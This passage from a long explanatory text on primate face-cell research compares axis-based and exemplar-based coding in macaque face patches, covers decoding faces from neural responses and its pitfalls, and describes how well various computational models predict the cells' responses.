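Both kinds of simulated cell had clear humps, while the curves of the AM cells were almost flat. The difference was significant in all three groups of cells, from the sparsest to the least sparse. Averaging over 300 directions could hide humps in some directions if there were troughs in others, so Chang and Tsao also measured how far the ratio was from 1, whether above or below, including for single directions. The AM cells' curves were again flatter, including in a comparison with exemplars of length 2.

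They checked several other ways in which an exemplar code could produce flat curves:

- Some of the 25 dimensions might not affect any AM cell, and directions made up of those would be flat for trivial reasons. Chang and Tsao built a new space from the STAs of the AM cells themselves, and the result held there too.
- A cell might weight distance along its STA more heavily than distance to the side. If the difference in weight were extreme, only the position along the STA would matter, which is another way for an exemplar cell to turn into an axis cell. The AM cells were flatter than simulated cells with a ratio of eight to one.
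- Cells in this part of the brain respond less to what they have just seen, and faces near the middle of each dimension appeared more often than extreme ones. This could flatten a hump. Chang and Tsao compared responses after a face close to the average along the relevant dimension with responses after a face far from it, and found no difference.

The 106 ML/MF cells also had flatter tuning than exemplar cells, in their case along the shape dimensions. So ML/MF and AM seem to use the same kind of code for different features.

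These results also count against the norm-based formula. Most faces in a random set have a length of about 1, so a sideways step of 0.67 increases their distance from the average by roughly a fifth, and a cell with ν = 1 should have a ratio of about 1.2. The AM curves showed no clear bend of either kind, though a trough much shallower than this would be hard to see.

### Predicting the response to new faces

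To measure how much of a cell's behaviour an axis explains, which a flat curve cannot show, Chang and Tsao fitted an axis model and an exemplar model to the responses of 32 cells to 1,900 faces. They then used each model to predict the responses to the remaining 100 faces, which they had shown ten times as often as the others to get cleaner averages. Each model reduces a face's 50 coordinates to one number, either its projection onto the axis or its distance from the exemplar, and passes that number through a cubic polynomial. Both models have 50 adjustable coordinates and the same number of polynomial coefficients, so neither can fit better just by having more parameters.

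The axis model explained 56.9 percent of the variance in the responses on average, and the exemplar model 41.7 percent. Even a perfect model would not reach 100 percent, because a cell's response to the same face varies from one showing to the next. To estimate this noise ceiling, Chang and Tsao split the showings of each face into two halves and used one half to predict the other. The Spearman–Brown correction adjusts for the extra noise from averaging only half the showings. The ceiling was about 71 percent, so the axis model explained 80 percent of the variance that any model could.

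The 15-point gap depends on the cap on exemplar length. By the derivation above, an exemplar model without that cap could come close to the axis model's score. The fits show that plausible faces make poor exemplars for these cells, which is the claim that matters for face recognition, but they do not show that a distance-based formula must fail.

The axis model also outperformed the exemplar model in the artificial network that Chang and Tsao had trained on identity. The network's final layer has one unit for each person. The axis model explained 80.0 percent of the variance in these units. The exemplar model, in which a unit responds most to its own person and less to others the more their faces differ, explained 67.5 percent. So a network trained to identify individuals can still use an axis code, even in its final layer.

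### Faces made to order

In the strongest test, Chang and Tsao computed a cell's STA while the electrode was still beside it, then showed the same cell 144 newly synthesized faces. The faces formed a 12-by-12 grid, varying along the STA in one dimension and along the orthogonal direction in which faces vary most in the other. Because these faces were not used to compute the STA, the computation did not force the response to have zero slope along the orthogonal direction. A poor estimate of the axis would have produced a slope in that direction, and a wrong theory would have produced a slope or a bend.

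Across 22 cells, the firing rate changed strongly along the STA and hardly at all orthogonal to it. Chang and Tsao measured the strength of tuning by averaging the responses at each position along an axis and taking the standard deviation of these averages. Orthogonal tuning was 8.5 percent as strong as tuning along the STA.

How close to zero is that? One can work out what noise-free cells would do on such a grid, if it runs from −1.2 to 1.2 in units of face space on both axes and an exemplar cell's rate falls in a straight line with distance:

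| Type of cell | Orthogonal tuning as a share of tuning along the preferred axis |
|---|---|
| Axis | 0% |
| Exemplar of length 1 | 39% |
| Exemplar of length 2 | 18% |
| Exemplar of length 4 | 9% |
| Norm-based, ν = 1 | 32% |

The measured value is well below the figures for an ordinary exemplar, the most extreme exemplar the fits allowed, and the norm-based formula. An exemplar of length 4 would match it, but no photograph in the database is close to that long. Noise also inflates the measured value, because the averages along a perfectly flat axis would still differ slightly by chance. Real cells do not respond linearly, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

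The experiment also shows roughly how much the unequal variances matter in practice. In the two-feature example, where the STA was 31 degrees off, equal steps along both axes would have given orthogonal tuning 60 percent as strong as tuning along the STA. The tilt in the recorded cells must have had a much smaller effect, at least in the one orthogonal direction, out of 49, that the grid covered for each cell.

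### Metamers and the sparse AM cells

Faces that differ only along the grid's orthogonal axis look like different people, but the cell responds to them almost identically. These faces are metamers for that cell, a term from colour vision, where two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look the same because they affect the eye's receptors equally.

Metamers explain the AM cells that had looked like detectors of particular individuals. Chang and Tsao found such sparse cells again with their synthetic faces. One responded strongly to only three of 25 faces, which did not obviously resemble each other. Its responses rose very steeply along the STA but barely changed along the main orthogonal axis, where the three faces were far apart.

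The threshold doesn't have to be very high to produce this behaviour. The two example cells from 2010 each responded strongly to two of 25 people, or 8 percent. If projections onto a cell's axis follow a bell curve, 8 percent of faces lie more than 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, so a cell that starts firing at that point would be just as selective. The faces that pass the threshold don't have to look alike either. If a total variance of 1 is spread evenly over 50 dimensions, two random faces are about 1.41 apart. Two faces with exactly the same projection onto the cell's axis are still about 1.40 apart, because they can differ in the other 49 dimensions.

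Chang and Tsao concluded that the face patches contain no detectors for specific individuals, because almost every cell they recorded had metamers (different faces that evoke the same response). This surprised them, since such detectors could easily be built from axis cells by adding a stage that amplifies the strongest match and suppresses the rest. They suggested that the brain measures faces in the face patches and identifies them elsewhere, for instance in the hippocampus, where the "Jennifer Aniston" cells are.

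Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, who had discovered those cells, accepted this reading of the face patches. He told Scientific American that their neurons "don't encode particular people at all; they just encode certain features". In Science News' *Brains encode faces piece by piece*, he said the leading explanation until then was that individual neurons respond to certain types of faces. That might work for the few dozen people someone meets regularly, but encoding everyone they encounter in a lifetime would take a great many neurons.

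Rossion and Taubert objected that the idea of one neuron for one face was a "straw man", because researchers had long proposed that populations of cells represent individual faces. This is a fair complaint about the press coverage, but it has less force against the experiments, because the exemplar model that Chang and Tsao tested and rejected is itself a population code. Each cell in that model responds to a range of faces around a preferred one, as in Valentine's exemplar-based account and widely used models of object recognition, and a face evokes graded activity in many cells.

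### Evidence for tuning around the average

The case against norm-based coding is weaker than the case against exemplars, because other recordings support it. Giese and Leopold used data from 157 neurons in the anterior part of the temporal lobe. The stimuli were photorealistic human faces made by combining 3D scans of heads. Starting from the average face, they moved towards a particular person and on past that person into caricature:

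face = average + λ × (person − average)

Here λ is the identity level. It is 0 for the average, 1 for the person and more than 1 for a caricature.

Most cells fired more as λ increased, and 78 percent of the tuning curves had a positive slope, compared with 76 percent in a simulated norm-based population and 29 percent in a simulated exemplar population. The exemplar figure was low because most of that population's preferred faces were ordinary ones near the middle of the space, and a caricature moves away from them. The norm-based model also explained 63 percent of the variance of the tuning curves, whereas the exemplar model's errors were larger than the variation in the curves. The two models did about equally well on paths from one person to another. Leopold, Bondar and Giese reported in 2006 that cells in this region were most often tuned around the average face.

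Giese and Leopold did not test an axis model. A path that only runs outward from the average face cannot distinguish a ramp from a V in any one cell, because both can rise along it. The proportion of rising curves across cells is more informative. If the preferred axes point in all directions, a face is as likely to lie on the falling side of a cell's ramp as on the rising side, so about half the slopes should be positive. Having 78 percent of the curves rise is hard to explain with plain ramps. It is easier to explain if cells fire little at the average face, because a rate close to zero can rise but can hardly fall.

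The 2005 comparison also differed from the later experiments in its faces and neurons. All the faces had the same average skin texture and differed only in 3D shape, so they varied little in the appearance features that AM cells prefer. Chang and Tsao noted the conflict with their own results and pointed out that the 2005 neurons were not specifically from AM.

However, recording location can no longer explain the conflict. Koyano, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Suppression of Average Facial Structure Shapes Neural Tuning*, used fMRI to find the patches, then recorded in ML, AM and a third patch, the anterior fundus (AF). In all three, cells were strongly tuned around the average face. This tuning was absent from the initial burst of firing and appeared afterwards, when the continuing response to faces close to the average became weaker. At the same time, the spikes of different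 cells became more synchronized, which Koyano and colleagues took as a sign of active inhibition. They suggest that this suppression helps recognition by removing what all faces have in common and leaving what is distinctive.

*Comparing visual responses in frontal versus temporal cortex macaque face patch neurons* (Gregg, Koyano and colleagues, 2026), a conference poster on recordings from two monkeys, gives the finding some further support. The monkeys saw macaque and human faces, including "antifaces", which lie on the opposite side of the average from a given person. Antifaces let researchers see both arms of a V-shaped response. Cells in AM, in a neighbouring perirhinal patch and in two frontal patches had this tuning around the average.

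Short-term adaptation does not explain the difference between the laboratories' results. Koyano and colleagues ruled it out as the cause of the weaker responses to average faces, and Chang and Tsao found that the preceding face did not change their tuning curves.

The choice of faces probably explains more. Morphing experiments use many faces close to the average, whereas a random draw from a space with many dimensions produces hardly any, because a face is near the average only if all its coordinates are small. If the variance were spread evenly over 50 dimensions, only about two of 2,000 random faces would lie within 0.7 of the average. The real variances were uneven, which widens the spread of distances, but faces close to the average must still have been rare. Suppression that affects only such faces would therefore be very hard to detect in Chang and Tsao's main data. Their 12-by-12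 grids included the middle of the space, but only about a dozen of the 144 faces lay within 0.35 of the average, and averaging along each axis would have diluted a small dip there.

Timing also matters, because Giese and Leopold counted spikes between 200 and 300 milliseconds after the image appeared, while Chang and Tsao counted them between 50 and 300. A long window combines the first burst with later spikes, even if the features a cell responds to change in between. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* examines such changes. But AM cells only begin to respond at about 124 milliseconds, so the last 100 milliseconds cover more than half of their possible response time within Chang and Tsao's window. A strong late effect on most faces should therefore have been visible in AM. Chang and Tsao also showed each face for just 150 milliseconds, which may have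 left less of a sustained response to suppress.

The two sets of results are compatible if the cells' distance term is weaker than the norm-based formula implies or applies mainly near the average. With ν = 1 and evenly spread variance, the projection n·s would have a variance of 0.02 across random faces and the length |s| a variance of about 0.01, so an axis model would explain about two thirds of such a cell's response variance. For the recorded cells, it explained four fifths of the explainable variance, and part of the remaining fifth may come from features outside the 50 dimensions or from interactions between features. A strong distance term that applied to all faces would have lowered that score, but late suppression of responses to nearly average faces would hardly have affected it.

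## Reconstructing faces from population activity

Faces that evoke the same firing rate in one cell usually evoke different rates in a cell with another axis, and with enough cells only one face fits all the rates. Chang and Tsao used this to reconstruct the face on the screen from the cells' responses. The reconstructions are striking, but they are weaker evidence for an axis code than the flat tuning curves.

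### Solving for the features

If each cell's rate is roughly a weighted sum of a face's features, one equation describes the whole population:

R = SF + C

R is the list of firing rates, F is the list of 50 feature values, and C holds each cell's rate for the average face. S is a table with one row per cell and one column per feature. Each row is the cell's axis multiplied by the slope of the cell's ramp along that axis. Decoding a face means solving the equation for F.

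Three cells and two features are enough to show the method:

| Cell | Slope for eye distance | Slope for face width | Rate for the average face | Rate for the face (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 10 | 21 |
| B | −3 | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Cells A and B follow the two mixed axes from the earlier examples. Let a, b and c be the amounts by which the three rates exceed the rate for the average face. The least-squares solution, F = (SᵀS)⁻¹Sᵀ(R − C), then works out as

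eye distance = (4a − 3b + 5c) / 50

face width = (3a + 4b) / 25

For the face (2, 1), the amounts are 11, −2 and 10, and the formulas return 2 and 1.

If noise makes cell A fire at 23 instead of 21, the estimate becomes (2.16, 1.24). No face would produce rates of exactly 23, 8 and 20 without noise, so the estimate is the face whose predicted rates come closest. Without cell C, the estimated eye distance would be 2.32, so adding C halves the error in eye distance. It does not reduce the error in face width, because C's rate does not depend on width.

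Geometrically, the three firing rates are a point in three-dimensional space. Since only two features vary, the noise-free responses to all possible faces lie on a plane. Noise pushes the point off the plane, and least squares finds the nearest point on it. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* similarly describes face space as a linear subspace of the population activity of real face cells.

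Experimenters don't know S in advance, so they use regression to fit the decoding weights to faces whose features are known. When the cells are noisy, the weights that minimize error are smaller, which moves every estimate towards the average face. If each cell's noise has a standard deviation of 2 and each feature has a variance of 1, regression multiplies the eye-distance estimate by 1/(1 + 4/50) = 0.93 and the width estimate by 1/(1 + 4/25) = 0.86. If the cells carry no information about the face, every estimate is close to the average face.

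### Leaving one face out

Every cell had responded to the same 2,000 faces, so Chang and Tsao could combine cells from different days into one list of firing rates per face. For each face in turn, they fitted a regression for each of the 50 features to the other 1,999 faces and used it to predict the features of the face left out. The active appearance model then converted the 50 predicted values into an image, just as it had produced the stimuli.

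According to *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, reconstructions from the 99 AM cells strongly resembled the faces the monkeys saw, and adding the 106 ML/MF cells improved them. AM cells gave better predictions of appearance features, and ML/MF cells of shape features, as their preferred axes would suggest. Because part of the improvement could have come from having more cells, Chang and Tsao compared groups of 99 cells. A mixture from both areas identified faces more accurately than 99 cells from either area alone.

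To measure identification, Chang and Tsao drew a set of faces at random and decoded the features of one from the cells' responses. They counted the decoding as correct if the decoded features were closer to that face's true features than to those of any other face in the set. With 40 faces and all 205 cells, the decoding was correct about 75 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent by chance.

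That score leaves room for large errors in the features, because random faces lie far apart in 50 dimensions. By a rough calculation, if the variance were spread evenly over the dimensions, a decoder that recovered only about 30 percent of the variance in the features would do as well. (The real variances were uneven, so the share would have to be higher.)

Chang and Tsao also tried two decoders that do not assume ramp-shaped tuning. The first found which of the 1,999 other faces had evoked the most similar population response and returned that face's features. The second averaged the features of the 50 best matches. Both did much worse than regression.

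The size of the space probably explains much of this. If variance were spread evenly across its dimensions, the closest of 1,999 random faces would typically be about 1.0 from the target, as far away as the average face. Uneven variances bring the closest face nearer, but a decoder that can only return faces it already has will often return one far from the target. Regression can combine weights learned from all the faces to reach points that none of them occupies.

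The same approach worked across views. For 46 AM cells, Chang and Tsao fitted one linear model to 2,000 frontal and 2,000 profile faces, using coordinates shared by a person's two views. The model identified both frontal and profile faces well above chance from a set that mixed the two views. A decoder would not need separate information about head orientation to use these cells.

### What human judges saw

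Distance in face space may not match how similar faces look to people, so Chang and Tsao showed reconstructions from all the cells to 78 people recruited online. In each trial, a participant saw a reconstruction, the face it was meant to reproduce, and another face, and chose which of the two faces looked more like the reconstruction. When the other face was a random one, participants chose correctly 88.3 percent of the time.

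In a harder version that imitated the test with 40 faces, Chang and Tsao drew 39 wrong faces and showed participants only the one closest to the reconstruction in face space, alongside the correct face. Participants chose correctly 69.6 percent of the time.

Comparing the participants' score with 50 percent, the score from guessing, understates the result. If the reconstruction held no information about the target, the closest of 39 other faces would nearly always be closer to the reconstruction than the target was. A person who judged similarity purely by distance in face space would then choose correctly only one time in 40. With the actual reconstructions, the same person would score about 75 percent, because the target was the closest of the 40 faces about that often. The participants scored fairly close to that, and Chang and Tsao attributed the shortfall to noise in people's decisions.

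### Where the realism comes from

The decoder outputs 50 numbers, and the active appearance model turns almost any 50 numbers of moderate size into a believable face. A reconstruction would therefore look like a person even if the cells had contributed no information. The model would have produced a face even if the monkey had been looking at an apple, and it would have shown a smiling person with a neutral expression.

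Modern image generators have made this problem more serious in human brain decoding. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) re-examined two methods that use such generators to reconstruct photographs from fMRI data. For one method, they shuffled the brain data so that it should have carried no information about the photographs. The results still looked convincing when they generated five images for each photograph and kept the one that resembled it most, a selection step the original study had used.

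In a later paper, *Phantom Evidence*, two of the same researchers (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) divide the probability of a convincing output when a method works by its probability when the method fails. Here, both probabilities are close to 1 for the property "looks like a real face", so realism is almost no evidence that the method works. For a correct choice among 40 faces, the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.025, a ratio of 30, so the identification score is much better evidence.

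Tests with only two options are easier to pass. Shirakawa and colleagues removed whole categories of photographs, such as skiing, from a decoder's training data and then tested it on them. The decoder frequently assigned none of the test photographs to the right category, yet it often scored above chance when it only had to choose between the right photograph and one other. The 88.3 percent that human judges achieved against random faces raises the same concern, but the harder test largely resolves it.

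Training data can restrict a decoder as well. Shirakawa and colleagues show that a linear decoder's output is a weighted sum of the feature lists it learned from, so it always lies in the space those lists span. The photographs in the human dataset they studied formed only about 40 clusters, with considerable overlap between training and test pictures. Chang and Tsao drew faces at random across all 50 dimensions of their face space, so their decoder could reach any point in that space but nothing outside it. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* compares reconstructions from early and late responses, using a different image generator. It also shows the best picture that generator could make from each face's true features, which separates the generator's errors from the decoder's.

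In their commentary on *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, Rossion and Taubert objected that the experiment did not include a null hypothesis, meaning a condition under which decoding should fail. They asked whether a space built from pictures of round fruit would have given a different result. The chance level of 1 in 40 is a null hypothesis for identification, and testing on faces left out of the fit guards against decoding noise. But the experiment lacked a control to show that decoding depends on face cells in particular. Other visual neurons might also support good reconstructions if their responses vary with the same features.

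Rossion and Taubert also asked why pooling cells from two monkeys should improve decoding. It does because more cells provide more measurements, whichever brain they come from. But no animal has access to the combined cells, so the decoding score describes the information in the sample and does not show what either monkey could recognize.

### Noise that cells share

Pooling also changes the noise. Cells firing at the same time share some of their variability. For example, many may fire more when an animal becomes more alert. Chang and Tsao recorded their cells one after another, which removes this shared noise from the combined data. They pointed out that a brain decoding faces this way would have to use cells firing simultaneously.

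If all three cells in the example fire 2 spikes too many, the decoded face shifts by 0.24 in eye distance and 0.56 in width. Using 100 copies of each cell, with the weights scaled down to match, would reduce the error from independent noise to a tenth of its original size, but the shift from the shared error would stay the same. Decoding accuracy that keeps rising as cells are added may therefore level off sooner in a real brain.

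Shared noise isn't always so harmful, because a decoder trained on simultaneous recordings can learn its pattern. If the extra spikes in the example were always equal across the three cells and there were no other noise, their three firing rates would be enough to solve for both features and the size of the shift. Without simultaneous recordings, we can't tell whether the 75 percent figure is too high or too low for cells that fire together.

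Trautmann and colleagues have since used two of their probes to record 1,127 units at once from ML and another face patch, where a unit is a single neuron or a group of neurons whose spikes could not be separated. They estimate that collecting the same dataset with single electrodes would have taken about two years. They also note that the same image can be perceived differently on different occasions, and data pooled from separate sessions cannot capture those differences.

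Faces in real scenes rarely appear alone, which adds another difficulty. Bao and Tsao (2018), in *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas*, showed monkeys a face beside another object and modelled each ML cell's response as a weighted average of its responses to each one alone. The median weight on the face was between 0.84 and 0.96 when the face was on the side of the visual field opposite the recorded hemisphere. When it was on the same side, the median ranged from 0.21 to 0.78, depending on the relative contrast of the two images.

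When the population response is a weighted average of the responses to a face and an object, a linear decoder returns the same weighted average of the features it would decode from each alone. If the response is 60 percent face and 40 percent object, the decoded features are mixed in the same proportions. The reconstructed image would still look like a face, but a different person's.

### Linear decoding from exemplar cells

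Successful linear decoding does not show that single cells follow axes. For example, two exemplar cells could prefer the faces (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each firing at 20 minus the squared distance from its preferred face. The face (2, 1) has squared distances of 2 and 10, so the cells fire at 18 and 10. Dividing the difference between these rates by 4 gives the face's first coordinate, eye distance, which is 2.

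This works for every face, as long as the rates stay above zero, because both squared distances contain the same term |s|², which cancels in the subtraction and leaves only a projection. The decoder is therefore exactly linear, even though both cells have a peak and neither has a flat null space.

If the firing rate falls with distance rather than its square, the cancellation is only approximate. Chang and Tsao simulated 2,000 exemplar units of this kind in the 50-dimensional space and ran PCA on their responses. The first 40 components were very close to weighted sums of the facial features, though no single unit was as close to linear as the top components. A regression could therefore decode faces from these units too.

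The evidence for axis tuning in single cells comes from responses that stay flat as faces vary at right angles to the spike-triggered average (STA), and from the predictions for individual cells, rather than from reconstruction. Reconstruction shows that a weighted sum of the cells' responses can extract the information about a face. It does not show that any later brain area computes such a sum or uses it to recognize someone.

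### Why axes might be useful

Chang and Tsao used simulations to investigate why the brain would prefer axes if both codes permit linear decoding. They trained a one-layer network to identify 200 faces from 200 input units, one for each face. In one version, an input unit signalled the distance from its face. In the other, it signalled the projection onto the axis through that face. They varied the number of dimensions and added noise to the inputs.

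Exemplar units did better when face space had few dimensions. Above six dimensions, the two codes performed about equally well.

Chang and Tsao explain the advantage of exemplars using points on a plane. No straight line can separate a point in the middle from the points surrounding it, but a circle can, and a distance-tuned unit provides a circular boundary. In more dimensions, a flat boundary can separate a point from the others much more easily. This is probably only part of the explanation, because the network's output units compete. With suitable weights and an adjustable offset for each unit, that competition can pick out a face in the middle even on a plane.

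With only ten input units, axis units gave fewer errors in spaces of more than three dimensions. Chang and Tsao compare this to colour, which a system could represent with many cells tuned to particular hues or with just three, for red, green and blue.

When the simulation was run again with 200 units and the noise was raised from 0.6 to 2.4 times the standard deviation of the inputs, axis units again did better than exemplar units above three dimensions. Outputs in the axis networks drew on many inputs and so averaged out more noise than outputs in the exemplar networks, which each depended mainly on the input tuned to their own face. However, the simulated noise was independent across units, and noise shared across cells could reduce this benefit.

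These results matter for AM only if its cells span enough dimensions. Chang and Tsao simulated axis units with the STAs of the 99 AM cells and estimated that at least 18 dimensions contributed to identifying faces, well above the range in which exemplar units did better.

The last proposed advantage is flexibility. The brain could use different weighted sums of the same axis cells' firing rates to identify a person, judge whether a face is male or female, or notice how a familiar face has changed. Exemplar cells can also support several linear readouts, as the two-cell example shows, but less efficiently. Those two cells gave only eye distance, and subtracting their rates adds their noise together. Cells A and B, which follow axes, give both eye distance and face width.

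## Which features the axes are made of

An axis code is a straight-line relationship, and whether a relationship is straight depends on the coordinates. For example, suppose an eyebrow darkens exactly one pixel in a column of five, and a cell's firing rate rises in equal steps as the brow moves up from pixel 1 to pixel 5. This cell follows an axis if brow height is one of the coordinates, but not if the coordinates are the five pixels. A cell that is linear in pixels multiplies the darkness of each pixel by a weight, so doubling the brow's darkness doubles its effect on the cell even if the brow stays in place. No set of weights makes the response depend on height alone.

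The cell's response is simple to describe in terms of the brow's height and darkness but not in terms of the pixels, even though the pixels contain the same information. The finding that face cells follow axes in a space of shape and appearance features therefore depends partly on the choice of features, and other features might describe the cells better.

### Scoring a set of features

Predicting responses to new faces, the test that set the axis model against the exemplar model, can also compare sets of features. A researcher fits each cell's firing rate as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and scores the predictions for the new faces by the share of the variance they explain:

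1 − [sum of (measured − predicted)²] / [sum of (measured − mean)²]

Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the cell's mean rate for every face scores 0.

*The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* compares the 50 shape and appearance features with two alternatives. One is eigenfaces, an older computer vision method that runs PCA directly on the pixels of whole face images, without first moving the landmarks to standard positions. The other is the final layer of the five-layer network that Chang and Tsao had trained to identify people. The scores for new faces were as follows, also given as shares of the 71.1 percent noise ceiling:

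| Features | Number used | Variance explained | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and appearance | 50 | 56.9% | 80% |
| Eigenfaces | 50 | 29.9% | 42% |
| Eigenfaces | 100 | 31.1% | 44% |
| Eigenfaces | 200 | 22.8% | 32% |
| Identity network | 52 | 30.2% | 42% |
| Identity network | 100 | 26.5% | 37% |
| Identity network | 200 | 17.7% | 25% |

Adding features eventually lowered the scores because each extra weight had to be estimated from noisy data. When a regression fits p weights to n faces, errors in the weights add roughly σ²p/n to the squared error on new faces, where σ² is the variance in the training responses that the features leave unexplained. With 1,900 training faces, going from 52 to 200 features raises this added error from about 3 percent of σ² to about 11 percent. Each training face appeared only a few times, so σ² was large, and the extra network units evidently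 did not add enough information to offset the increase in error.

A fair comparison gives every model about the same number of features. A network layer with thousands of units therefore has to be reduced, usually by running PCA on its activity and keeping the leading components. Chang and Tsao instead drew 52 of the network's 500 output units at random and averaged the scores over 100 draws. With 52 weights and a constant, the network model had about as many free parameters as the axis model, which used 50 coordinates and a polynomial.

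Eigenfaces probably did badly for the reason the eyebrow example suggests. When a face gets wider or its eyes move up, many pixels change, and how they change depends on how dark the moving parts are. These changes are close to linear only when the movement is small. Separating shape from appearance removes most of this difficulty.

The comparison was not quite fair to the alternatives, though, because the active appearance model had also generated the stimuli. Its 50 numbers therefore captured every difference between the 2,000 faces, whereas photographs of real people also differ in lighting, hair and other respects that those numbers may miss. The comparison also used only the final layer of a small network. That network's score, 42 percent of the ceiling, was close to the 48.5 percent that an earlier study reached using an object-classification network to predict other cells in inferotemporal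 cortex.

### Photographs instead of synthetic faces

Chang, Egger and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining face representation in the primate brain using different computational models*, repeated the comparison without this home advantage. They recorded from AM while monkeys looked at 2,100 photographs of real faces, and they tested a much wider range of models:

- The active appearance model and eigenfaces returned from 2017.
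- A 3D morphable model describes a head as a solid surface with a pattern of colour on it, and treats the lighting and the viewpoint as separate quantities.
- Deep networks trained to identify faces stood in for the engineering state of the art.
- Networks trained to classify objects included CORnet-Z, a simple feedforward network whose training images were not of faces.
- The beta-VAE is a generative network that learns, without labels, to compress an image into a short list of numbers from which it can redraw the image.

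The active appearance model, which describes faces using landmarks and warped pixels, explained the responses better than every other model except CORnet-Z, including the 3D morphable model, the beta-VAE and the face-identification networks. It matched CORnet-Z on some sets of face images and beat it on others, although the networks have far more adjustable parameters. So the 2017 result did not depend on synthetic stimuli.

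The face-identification networks' poor performance surprised Chang and colleagues, since AM is the patch that distinguishes individuals best. They attributed much of it to illumination. A network trained to identify the same person in sunlight and in a dim room learns to discard the lighting, so its units hardly respond to it, whereas AM cells do. If 60 percent of a cell's explainable variance came from differences between people and 40 percent from differences in lighting, a network that had discarded the lighting completely could explain at most 60 percent. The active appearance model has no separate variable for lighting, but a shadow on one cheek changes the warped pixels and therefore the appearance features.

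A network trained on general objects but not on faces predicts the cells' responses better than models specialized for faces. Training to classify objects puts less pressure on a network to discard differences between pictures of a face, and a regression can pick out whichever of those differences a cell responds to.

Networks had done better in other comparisons. When Raman and Hosoya simulated four past face-patch experiments on a range of convolutional networks, the higher layers matched the anterior patches reasonably well. This is compatible with the result of Chang and colleagues, who scored the response to each picture. A network layer can have the same proportion of view-tolerant units as AM, and the same preference for appearance, even if its units respond to quite different pictures.

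Human fMRI results are similar to the AM recordings. Jiahui et al. (2023), in *Modeling naturalistic face processing in humans with deep convolutional neural networks*, compared fMRI responses to moving, natural faces with networks trained to recognize individuals. The fMRI responses matched the networks' intermediate layers, which still carry attributes such as age, but not the later layers, which extract identity regardless of view.

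The networks in the 2021 comparison are old and small by present standards, so the ranking does not show that landmark-based features beat deep networks in general. The comparison's finding that AM retains information a pure identity code would discard is more durable.

### Undoing the rendering

If the cells follow lighting as well as identity, a model that recovers everything that went into making the image might be better. Computer graphics produces a picture of a face from a 3D shape, a surface texture, a light source and a viewpoint, and a network can learn to recover these from the picture. Yildirim and colleagues built such an inverse-graphics network in 2020. They rendered faces with a 3D graphics program, so they knew the correct shape, texture and lighting for every image, and trained the network's intermediate stages to produce those values. According to *Disentangled deep generative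 models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network* (2024), this network matched primate face representations better than networks trained on identity did.

This fits the illumination result, since a network trained to output the lighting cannot discard it. It does not establish that the brain runs a graphics program backwards, because people had to choose the causes in advance and supply labelled examples, which infant monkeys do not receive. *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles* reports that a disentangled generative model, trained without such labels, learned many of the same dimensions. This makes the labels seem less essential and suggests that the dimensions reflect how face images vary as much as they reflect the choices of the people who wrote the graphics program.

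The same unsupervised model did not seem to capture fine details such as the relative size and position of the eyes and nose. Its developers could not tell whether the model or the images caused this, but they considered it further evidence that the face system codes faces as wholes.

The part-swapping experiment in *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* points the other way, since the neurons mostly followed single parts rather than combinations. An axis code with local features predicts exactly that. If a cell adds a contribution from the eyes to one from the mouth, then replacing one monkey's eyes with another's changes its rate by the same amount, say four spikes per second, whatever mouth is below them. A cell that recognized a whole face would respond to the right eyes only in the right company. (The middle patches may differ, since the rest of a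 cartoon face amplified the effect of a single feature there.)

Axis coding is compatible with cells that respond to local parts of the face, but a limited set of principal components can only approximate their responses. To describe a cell that responds only to changes in the eyes, a regression must combine several components so that their effects on the mouth and hairline cancel. This cancellation could be exact with all the components, but it can only be approximate with 25 shape and 25 appearance components. The mismatch may account for some of the variance that the axis model leaves unexplained.

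### Axes for objects that are not faces

Shape and appearance features require landmarks that can be matched across images, such as the corner of the eye on faces. A chair and a cat share no such landmarks, so to extend the axis model to objects, Bao, She, McGill and Tsao (2020) used AlexNet, a network trained to classify photographs. They passed images of objects through the network and ran PCA on the activity in one of its late layers, which made each image a point in a space of network features.

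The two leading components of that space are easy to describe. One runs from spiky objects to stubby ones and the other from inanimate objects to animate ones. Together they divide the space into quarters, and Bao and colleagues found that different parts of inferotemporal cortex prefer different quarters:

| | Animate | Inanimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Stubby** | Face patches | A further set of patches for compact objects |
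| **Spiky** | Body patches | A region between the known patches, whose preferences had been unclear |

On this account, the patches divide up one object space. A face patch is where cells' axes point towards stubby, animate things, and nothing unique to faces is needed to explain why it exists. Cells outside the face patches also follow axes, with responses that ramp along one direction and change little at right angles to it.

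These more general coordinates are harder to interpret. An experimenter can draw how the first shape component changes a face, but a component of a network layer is a weighted sum of thousands of unit activities, and one learns what it means by looking at the images at either extreme of the component. Names such as "spiky" and "animate" summarize those images. A map of broad object types also does not show which features distinguish one face from another, because all faces lie close together in it.

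### Recordings from people

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, showed 500 photographs from 50 object categories to 14 patients with epilepsy. Surgeons had placed electrodes deep in the patients' brains to find the source of their seizures. The researchers recorded from 692 sites in ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the temporal lobe, and 382 sites in the amygdala and hippocampus, in the medial temporal lobe. Ventral temporal cortex corresponds roughly to the region that contains the face patches in monkeys.

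At the sites in ventral temporal cortex, Cao and colleagues measured the power of electrical fluctuations between 70 and 170 cycles per second instead of the spikes of single cells. This power tracks the average firing of the neurons around the electrode contact. They described each photograph by the activity of a deep network and related those features to the power using partial least squares, a form of regression that finds the combination of features that varies most closely with the response and handles many correlated features. They then tested whether the relationship was stronger than in shuffled data.

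In the fusiform gyrus, 41 percent of the visually responsive sites on the left and 44 percent on the right passed this test, compared with 25 percent in the left inferior temporal gyrus. Few sites in the medial temporal lobe passed, and only the anterior hippocampus had more passing sites than expected by chance, with four on each side.

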